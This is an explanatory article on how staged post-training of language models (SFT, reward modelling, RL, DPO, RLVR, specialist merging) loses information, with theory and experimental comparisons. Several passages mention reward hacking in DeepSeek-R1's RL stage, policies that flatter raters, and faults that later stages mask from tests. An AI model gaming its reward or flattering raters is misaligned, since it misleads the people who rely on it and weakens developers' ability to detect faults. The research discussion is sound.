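# Information Lost Between the Stages of Language-Model Post-Training

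## The stages of post-training and what each hands to the next

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, or token, given the text before it. It learns to do this during pre-training, when developers train it to predict a very large body of general text. After pre-training, the model can continue a document plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is all later training meant to shape how the model behaves.

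Most developers post-train in stages. In the classic version, the model first learns to imitate example responses. People or other AI systems then compare responses in pairs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce responses that the second scores highly. A stage boundary, or handoff, is the point where one stage ends and the next starts from what it produced. Usually the next stage receives only a saved copy of the model's weights (a checkpoint), a dataset, or a number for each response. A rater's reasons, the instructions a writer worked under and the responses a model has stopped giving can all be lost. This is often harmless, but in some cases it may affect whether a model becomes misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend, such as deception, sycophancy or sabotage, and whether anyone can detect this later.

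### One prompt through three stages

The standard pipeline comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which used it to turn the pre-trained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare responses. A single question can illustrate what happens to that work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses one from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback: "Do you know who the South African president is?"

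Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, called demonstrations. Suppose a contractor answers the question with "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa." Call the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. A model with weights $\theta$ builds its probability for the whole response one token at a time, a factorisation that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use as the basis for comparing all post-training methods:

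$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged ($\mathbb{E}$) over the set of demonstrations $D_{\text{demo}}$. With $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

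A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so training pushes hardest on the parts of the demonstration that the model gave low probability. In InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 prompts and produced a new set of weights. The loss doesn't depend on an example's provenance, meaning who wrote the response, whether the writer looked the answer up or guessed, and what guidelines applied.

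The next stage needs comparisons between responses. In PRISM, one model answered the South Africa question with "Jacob Zuma". Another said the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. Two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better (chosen, $y_w$) and the other as worse (rejected, $y_l$), make a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues collected pairs in bulk by asking contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

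A reward model then learns to give any response a single score, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its weights. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 under which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

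$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training the reward model means choosing $\phi$ to make the recorded choices in the preference data $D_{\text{pref}}$ as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

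Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A response with a high score may therefore still be bad, if the alternatives were worse.

The South African pair shows a more practical difficulty. The two answers differ in accuracy, caution, and length, but the label records only which one won. Ouyang and colleagues saw a possible result of this in InstructGPT, which tended to hedge on simple questions. They suspected that their instruction to reward humility had led contractors to prefer hedged answers, and that the reward model had learned this preference.

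In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage the model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{prompt}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

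$D_{\text{prompt}}$ is a set of prompts without answers, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model in training writes the response. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the frozen SFT checkpoint. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the model's own responses. It measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely as it was under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gets a penalty of 0.23. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates.

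InstructGPT's RL stage used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. What the contractors knew about good answers could reach this stage only through the SFT weights and the reward model's scores. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the model being trained had 175 billion.

### Three kinds of loss

Later stages of post-training cannot use information that earlier stages did not record. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so disagreement was common. But to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, and the data for those pairs don't show what a second person would have chosen.

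Other information is recorded but never reaches the training objective. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training project led by the Allen Institute for AI, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The project averaged the four ratings, took the top response as chosen, and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Averaging can give a helpful but dishonest response the same score as an honest but unhelpful one. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek had a model judge each pair four times, averaged the judgments, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the reward model is never trained on near ties.

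Later training can also overwrite what a model learned earlier. Ouyang and colleagues found that RL lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and called this decline an "alignment tax". Mixing pre-training text into the RL updates reversed much of it. In Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after the second stage and 85.5 after the third, while its score on a mathematics test rose from 31.5 to 43.7. In the 405-billion-parameter version, the safety average fell from 87.7 to 85.5 and then rose to 86.7, so later stages do not always lower it. A lower score also doesn't prove that the earlier behaviour has vanished from the weights, since the model may only show it less often.

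The table shows where each kind of loss tends to occur. One entry is coverage, which is how much probability a model or dataset gives to the responses a later stage needs. If the SFT model almost never writes a certain kind of good answer, raters have few examples to compare and RL has few to reinforce.

| Handoff | What crosses | What can drop out | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers to SFT | Prompts and response texts | Provenance: who wrote a response, what they knew, which instructions they had | Unrecorded or discarded |
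| SFT to preference data | Weights, and responses sampled from them | Good responses the model rarely writes (poor coverage) | Unrecorded |
| Raters to reward model | One chosen and one rejected response | Reasons, strength of preference, disagreement | Unrecorded or discarded |
| Reward model to RL | One number per response | Which quality earned the score, and how sure the raters were | Discarded |
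| RL to a later stage | Weights, or a dataset of the best responses | Failed attempts; earlier behaviour that no reward protected | Discarded or overwritten |

### Removing or replacing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model straight on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the RL objective above has an exact solution. For a reward $r$, the best model is

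$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But the equation can run backwards, expressing the reward through the model: $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model and its frozen reference. Let $h_\theta(y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ measure how much likelier training has made a response. Then

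$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

DPO removes the separate reward model and a round of sampling from the pipeline. It does not recover information missing from the preference labels, because it trains on the same pairs and makes the same assumption about how people choose. Whether using a separate reward model loses more information is a theoretical question.

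RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model in the RL stage with a program, such as an answer checker or a unit test. Lambert and colleagues, who coined the name, replaced $r_\phi(x,y)$ with a function that returns 10 if the response is correct and 0 if not. They applied it to about 30,000 prompts, which covered school and competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model, but its reward conveys less about the response. On the South African question, it could confirm the name but would give the same reward with or without the advice to check a recent source. It also gives the full reward to correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

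### Staged training, unified training and detection

Staged training runs the stages one after another, each with its own data and objective. Unified training, which some researchers call end-to-end or single-stage training, merges two or more stages into one run or objective. The difference is one of degree. DPO merges reward modelling with the optimisation that follows it, so Liu and colleagues class it as a one-stage method, but a pipeline that runs SFT, then DPO, then RLVR is still staged.

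The choice could affect how easily developers detect misalignment. Detecting can mean noticing a fault, which is finding by any test that the model misbehaves, or locating it, which is finding which data or stage it came from. In a staged pipeline, developers can look for the source by running the same test on the checkpoint after each stage and seeing where the result changes. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use what they internally represent, did this with OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, whose developers have published those checkpoints. Outsiders cannot do the same with a model released only in its final form.

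A fault may start in one stage's data but appear only after the next stage brings it out, so the checkpoint where it first appears doesn't necessarily show which stage introduced it. A later stage may also mask a fault, making it less visible to tests without removing it, and anyone who tests only the final model would then miss it.

### The recipes from 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT's sequence of SFT, reward modeling and RL set the pattern for the next two years, though developers increasingly repeated the stages. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with several rounds of RL, using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta dropped RL on newly generated responses. It used the reward model only to filter candidate responses for SFT and DPO, over six rounds.

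Tülu 3 gave open researchers a simpler sequence of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept this sequence in *Olmo 3* for two lines of models from the same base: "Think", which reasons at length before answering, and "Instruct", which answers directly. A third line, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the pre-trained base. They released the data and the checkpoint from every stage, which is why research on what each stage does so often uses OLMo.

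DeepSeek had already tried that shortcut on a much larger model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped SFT and learned from rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper format. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the lab therefore alternated between SFT and RL. It trained the model on a few thousand demonstrations, then used RL on reasoning tasks. It then used rejection sampling, in which the model writes many responses and developers keep the best. These became part of a new SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. A last RL stage added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found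 that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, describes the result as a loop in which each stage collects material for the next. Filtering limits what that material contains, though, because the SFT round after rejection sampling trains on the successful responses and leaves out the failed attempts.

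In 2026 many recipes split up. Developers now often train several specialists, each with its own SFT and RL, and then merge them into one model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which they adopted largely because mixing every skill in one RL run made the skills compete. Lambert and Timbers trace the method to MiMo Flash v2 in January 2026. The final model, or student, writes its own responses, and the specialist for that kind of task supplies its probabilities for each token. DeepSeek, which used more than ten teachers, gives the objective in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) as

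$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th of $N$ specialists and $w_i$ its weight. This is the same divergence as in the RL objective, but it now pulls the student towards its teachers and is the whole of the loss.

The approach spread quickly after June. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of five specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) one of seven and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) one of twelve. These models are "unified" in that each ends up as one set of weights, but the training is still staged, and the merger is one more handoff with losses of its own. Motif 3's developers switched off the answer checkers during merging, so a student response that a checker would fail still counts as good if the specialist gives it high probability. They also passed on only the teacher's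 probability for the token the student had written, while DeepSeek used the teacher's full distribution over the vocabulary. The divergence is also computed in a direction that favours the teacher's most confident continuations. Solar Open 2's developers welcome this for transferring skills, but it seems a poor way to preserve the range of a teacher's responses.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the most informative case for alignment. Beam's developers trained one expert for reasoning and agentic tasks and another, the alignment expert, for helpfulness, safety and conversation. During merging, only one expert scores each response, depending on the type of task. When the agentic expert scores a response to a coding task, the loss does not reflect what the alignment expert would have done.

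Merging specialist models can preserve most of their benchmark gains. The method in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) produced a student that recovered 97.0% of six specialists' average gain, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. That figure does not cover behaviour outside the benchmarks.

The field has not settled on one order either. Lambert and Timbers list Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 among recent models whose published recipes omit this kind of merger. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA merged four specialists after RL for one model but not for the other. In *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), distillation comes before RL. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes SFT, RL, DPO and then a further stage to align the model with a written charter. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), three of the six models went through SFT last, starting from a merged RL model. For most of that stage,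 the developers did not filter the examples for correctness.

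## Theory of the information lost through a reward model

DPO uses the same preference pairs as the two stages it replaces, reward modelling and RL, which together are often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Academic and industry comparisons have repeatedly found that DPO does worse than RLHF, though it should do at least as well if every extra step can lose information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why.

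### The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality is a theorem about chains of steps. Suppose that someone produces B from A, and then C from B alone. C cannot contain more information about A than B does:

$$A \to B \to C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(A;C) \le I(A;B)$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. A stage that works only from an earlier stage's output may make that output clearer, but it cannot restore information that the earlier stage lost.

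In two-stage training, the chain starts with the judgements $J$ that raters would make. These give the preference data $D_{\text{pref}}$, which give the reward model $r_\phi$, which gives the trained language model $\pi_\theta$. RL researchers call this last model the policy. If the SFT checkpoint, the prompts and the random numbers used in training are held fixed, then

$$I(J;\pi_\theta) \;\le\; I(J;r_\phi) \;\le\; I(J;D_{\text{pref}})$$

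The labels used to train a reward model can hold very little information. Swamy and colleagues trained on about 92,900 pairs. Each label has two possible values, so the labels together hold at most about 92,900 bits, or less than 12 kilobytes.

DPO has one fewer step where information can be lost. However, the inequality only sets an upper limit on how much information each method can keep, and a method can keep much less than its limit, so the inequality does not guarantee that DPO loses less.

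The RL stage may generate millions of new responses, but sampling them adds no new human judgements. The reward model scores them, and all its information about the raters comes from the original pairs. If it overrates hedged answers, it will overrate them in every new batch. Swamy and colleagues point out that one could, in principle, compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling, by working backwards from complete responses to the value of each token. If people label the new responses, their labels do add information from outside the chain.

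### When two stages give the same result as one

Swamy and colleagues proved that under idealised conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Their proof compares two ways of scoring a response. A "global" reward model is the usual kind, which reads the whole response and outputs a number. A "local" one is a policy used as a scorer, and its score is the log-probability that the policy gives the response:

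$$r_\pi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = \log\pi(y\mid x)$$

DPO trains a local reward model, with the reference model's log-probability subtracted.

The basic theorem is that, under three assumptions, two-stage training gives the same policy as direct maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. The first assumption is that the reward models can express exactly the same scoring functions as the policies. The second is that both stages find the true optimum. The third is that there is no reference model, so the RL stage has a bonus for entropy $\mathbb{H}$ (variety in the responses) in place of the usual penalty.

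The proof is short. Both methods begin by fitting the Bradley-Terry loss to the same data over the same set of functions, so they find the same best fit. Call the directly trained policy $\hat\pi$. The fitted reward is then $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, and the RL stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{H}(\pi) \;=\; -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

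A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best the RL stage can do is return $\hat\pi$. This argument holds for any number of pairs and whichever responses they contain.

A second theorem brings back the reference model and shows that two-stage training is equivalent to DPO under one more assumption, called realisability, which is that the network can represent the best of all possible policies. This assumption is needed because the target is now the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $e^{\hat r}$ and rescaled, and a network that can represent each factor may be unable to represent the product.

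A similar result holds for demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains the model on pairs in which the demonstration is the chosen response and the model's own attempt is the rejected one. For a linear version of the method, the average update equals the SFT update. The model's own samples contribute nothing on average, because their expected contribution is the gradient of the sum of the model's probabilities, which is always 1. This result needs no assumption about what the network can represent.

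Real systems break these assumptions. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, so the two could hardly express the same functions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed each case with unlimited data. They judged a policy by its expected true reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

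| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy model express the best policy? | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two-stage training and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same functions; otherwise either can win |

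The loss through a reward model is harmful in the third row, where the reward model is too simple to represent what the raters wanted and the policy learns its errors. In the second row the reward model is an advantage, because the RL stage can use an accurate score to find the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead fits the preference labels directly, and the policy that fits them best may not be the one with the highest reward. Shi and colleagues reproduced these patterns with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they weakened by freezing some of its layers.

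### A gap where the theory predicts none

Swamy and colleagues tested the equivalence on a summarisation task, in which models condense forum posts into a few sentences. They trained models from the open Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on the same pairs. The reward model differed in design only by one extra layer that turned its output into a number, so the two could express roughly the same functions.

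They compared offline training, which uses only the fixed set of pairs, with online training, which uses responses from the model itself. The offline method was DPO. For the online method, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. They then ran DPO on the new pairs with the same settings. This single round of sampling is much simpler than the RL in most pipelines, but it means that only the training data differs between the two methods.

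Online training did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a later run with varying amounts of data, its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. Extra training steps did not explain this, because both methods used the same number of steps. Bias in GPT-4o's judgments did not explain it either, since online training also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise. A round of online training even improved a model already trained with DPO, although the reward model was trained on the same pairs that DPO had used.

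Other researchers have found the same ordering. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists several studies in which offline DPO did worse than online methods and collecting new pairs from the updated model at each round gave much better results.

### Five explanations that fall short

One of the six hypotheses Swamy and colleagues considered is that a model's own responses are more useful to train on. They argue against it using the data processing inequality. The labels on those responses come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so the labels are redundant. This argument is theoretical rather than experimental, and it is weaker than it looks because redundant examples can still make learning easier, even if they add no new information about the raters.

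Another explanation is that offline methods let the policy drift too far from its reference model. They can reliably keep it close only if the preference data have good coverage. The researchers accept that this contributes to the gap, but earlier work had added an explicit penalty for drift to DPO without fully closing it, and some methods with no reference model perform well. In their own runs, the online and offline methods used the same form of penalty.

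Offline training might instead face a harder optimisation problem. Online and offline training used the same optimiser, so the remaining possibility was that redundant examples reduce the computation needed, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original squares already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training and used the reward model to label the new responses, but the win rate barely changed.

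Reward models might also make better use of varied data, and the original pairs came from many different models. In a test of this hypothesis, the SFT model wrote every response and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training from the SFT checkpoint then only matched offline DPO, but a further online round still improved the DPO model, which the hypothesis does not predict.

The fifth hypothesis is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the scorer picks one. Global reward models picked better responses than local ones, which in turn did better than those implied by DPO. But the three also ranked in this order on held-out pairs of familiar responses. Better generalisation therefore cannot be the root cause, because it does not explain why global reward models are also more accurate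 on familiar data.

### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but must know the right direction at every junction to produce one.

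DPO has to learn a policy, which is harder than learning a global reward model. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probability for the next token must reflect how well all the possible continuations would turn out, whereas a global reward model only has to score the finished response. Finding the best policy for a reward requires solving an RL problem, but a policy's implied reward can be computed with just a logarithm. The policy and the reward contain equivalent information, but the policy may be much harder to learn from a limited number of preference pairs.

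On this view, the reward model narrows the search. If the true reward is fairly simple, and if training finds simple reward functions from fewer examples, then the RL stage needs to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many complicated ones that fit the labels by accident. A further theorem supports part of this view. If the RL stage loses nothing, and if the reward implied by the best policy in the smaller set is simple, then two-stage training gives the same result as maximum likelihood over that set.

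This is compatible with the data processing inequality, which counts all the information that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard measures therefore miss what learners with limited computing power can gain from computation. It proposes a separate measure, epiplexity, for the structure that such learners can extract from data. Its example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules and self-play alone. Training added almost no information in the classical sense, yet AlphaZero's networks learned a great deal. In the same way, an RL stage can make what is already in a reward model usable without adding any human judgements.

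Swamy and colleagues tested their hypothesis on tasks where the gap between online and offline training should disappear. When the summaries were only two words long, producing one was hardly more complex than judging one, and online training gained only about 1 percentage point. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a reference text. A reward model would have to learn the reference summary to predict that score, and a model that had learned it could simply write it out. Online training brought no improvement on this task. An extra pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the models could still improve.

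Results for reward models of different sizes also support the idea that judging summaries is simple. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

Shi and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a reward model could need fewer examples than DPO. Suppose a response has $d$ measurable features and raters care about only $k$ of them. In a two-token task with a linear model, the reward model's error after $n$ comparisons can fall to the order of $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constants, these bounds are about $345/n$ and $1{,}000/n$. DPO loses the benefit of sparsity because the value of the first token also depends on what the reference model is likely to write next, which can involve every feature. However,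 the reward model's lower error requires a method that restricts it to $k$ features, which is hard to compute at scale. A more efficient method has an error bound that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and this bound shows no advantage at the large sample sizes where DPO's lower bound applies.

A clear online advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as producing would count against the hypothesis. So would a gap that remains however many pairs the models are trained on, because with unlimited data DPO should learn the generator fully and catch up. Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data and found a roughly constant gap. They infer that summarisation needs far more pairs than they had, which is possible, but the prediction that the gap will close remains unconfirmed. They also expect larger gaps on longer tasks, such as multi-turn conversation and agentic work, so not finding them would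 be further evidence against the hypothesis.

Their own experiment with narrow data also fits the hypothesis poorly. Judging summaries was still easier than writing them, yet online training from the SFT checkpoint no longer beat DPO. This result seems more consistent with the view that models learn most from responses like their own.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge one part of the explanation. They agree that the reward implied by a DPO-style policy is often less accurate than a separate reward model, but they show that the policy can recognise good answers without learning to produce them. It only has to raise the probability of correct answers relative to the reference model. Raising a correct answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion gives it a clearly higher score, but the model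 will still almost never write it.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model trained in the DPO style generated no correct routes, but it distinguished correct from incorrect ones on new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

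Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to wording. A separate reward model scores a response using its internal representation of the text, which tends to reflect meaning. The implied reward depends more on the particular tokens, so training on one phrasing can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even move it in the wrong direction. In one experiment, models learned to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. When the researchers reworded those statements, separate reward models still ranked all of them correctly, while implied rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

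Separate reward models do not always have the advantage. After training on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, they scored 75.2% on similar data, against 64.6% for implied rewards. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not target, implied rewards scored 72.0%, against 62.1% for separate reward models.

This account could also explain the ROUGE-L result. ROUGE-L rewards exact word matches, so a scorer that relies on exact words is not at a disadvantage. Razin and colleagues still accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why two-stage training produces better policies, even if it does not explain why separate reward models are more accurate.

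The online advantage may also depend on scale. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to judge computer code, found that an online method beat offline DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 at 14 billion. The online models trained with verifiable rewards, so the simplicity of a learned reward model cannot explain their lead. The online advantage is well established but probably has more than one cause. Of the several proposed, the generation-verification gap is the best developed.

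### What comparisons cannot identify

Some information is missing from preference pairs however many there are. Since the pairs fix only differences between rewards for the same prompt, each prompt can have its own arbitrary constant $f(x)$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

Two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. The second result comes from the original DPO paper, and *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) uses it to relate DPO to other methods. In the formula for the best policy, the constant multiplies the probability of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which the normalising term $Z(x)$ cancels. In the RL stage, the constant raises or lowers the rewards of all responses to a prompt equally, so it does not change which responses training favours.

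The constant does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. If a reward model gives 6 to an answer about the South African president and 2 to an answer about a drug dose, it does not follow that the first answer is better, because another reward model could fit every comparison equally well and give them 0 and 10. A developer who keeps all responses that score above 4, or who looks for topics with low average scores, is relying partly on numbers that the data did not determine. Liu and colleagues recommend fixing a normalisation or reading the scores only as rankings.

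Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general account of this problem, which they call partial identifiability. They group reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the rewards in a group lead to the same result in that use. They also prove a counterpart of the data processing inequality, which states that anything computed from an object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the object itself does.

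Their theorems show what different kinds of comparison can determine, given unlimited data and raters who behave as the model assumes. Comparisons of complete behaviours determine the total reward up to a constant, but not how it is divided among the steps. For a language model, the labels therefore do not show which sentence led a rater to prefer a response. In their setting, people can compare behaviours with different starting points, so one constant applies to all of them. Raters of language models normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. Comparisons across prompts would remove some of this ambiguity.

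Noisy raters can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect rater always picks the better response, whether it is slightly better or far better, so the labels show only which response is better. If raters make more mistakes on close calls, how often they pick each response also shows how large the difference is. Developers need several labels for the same pair to observe that frequency directly, and InstructGPT had only one for most pairs. Inferring the size of the difference also requires an assumption about the pattern of mistakes, which may be wrong when developers pool raters who want different things.

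Skalse and colleagues find that most of this ambiguity is harmless when the reward is used for its usual purpose, computing the best policy in the same environment. Using a reward in a new environment is riskier, especially if it was learned from demonstrations. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal odds. Rewards of 1 and 1 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 5 and −3, so an expert would behave identically under either pair. If the first outcome becomes certain in the new environment, the action is worth 1 under the first pair and 5 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can be almost completely unconstrained wherever the odds change.

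### Information loss, misalignment and inspection

All of these results concern how well a policy scores on its task. Swamy and colleagues measured the quality of summaries, and Shi and colleagues measured expected reward. Neither group asked whether the choice of method affects how likely a model is to deceive its users or sabotage their work.

Losing information about raters can improve the policy. If raters tend to favour long answers, a reward model that fails to learn this habit has lost information about their judgements, but the policy may be better for it. A policy can also retain a great deal of information about what raters like and use it to flatter them. Mutual information measures how much information is retained, whether it reflects the raters' values or their mistakes.

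It also doesn't measure how easily people can inspect a model. An encrypted file contains everything in the original, but nobody can read it without the key. A two-stage pipeline may lose information and still give developers a useful reward model to examine. They can give it an honest answer and a flattering one to the same prompt and see which scores higher. They can make the same comparison with a DPO model and its reference, but the paraphrase experiment suggests that the result may depend more on how they word the two answers.

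## Experiments that keep or discard rater disagreement

Suppose ten raters compare two answers to a question, and six prefer the first. On a second pair of answers, all ten prefer the first. Developers often combine such votes by majority, so both pairs enter the preference data with the same hard label, which marks the first answer as chosen and the second as rejected. A soft label records the share of raters who preferred the first answer, which is 0.6 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

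The two kinds of label train a reward model towards different scores. Let $p$ be the label and $\Delta$ the first answer's score minus the second's. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and it is lowest at $\Delta = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. For the 6–4 split, this is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The majority label sets $p$ to 1 for both pairs, and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. Nothing in the label tells the model to be less sure about the contested pair.

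Taking a majority vote is different from asking one rater per pair, as OpenAI usually did for InstructGPT. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, a rater picked at random prefers it with probability 0.6. Each label is noisy, but over many similar pairs the loss averages out to the soft-label loss. A majority vote picks the first answer every time, so the model is trained as if all raters preferred it.

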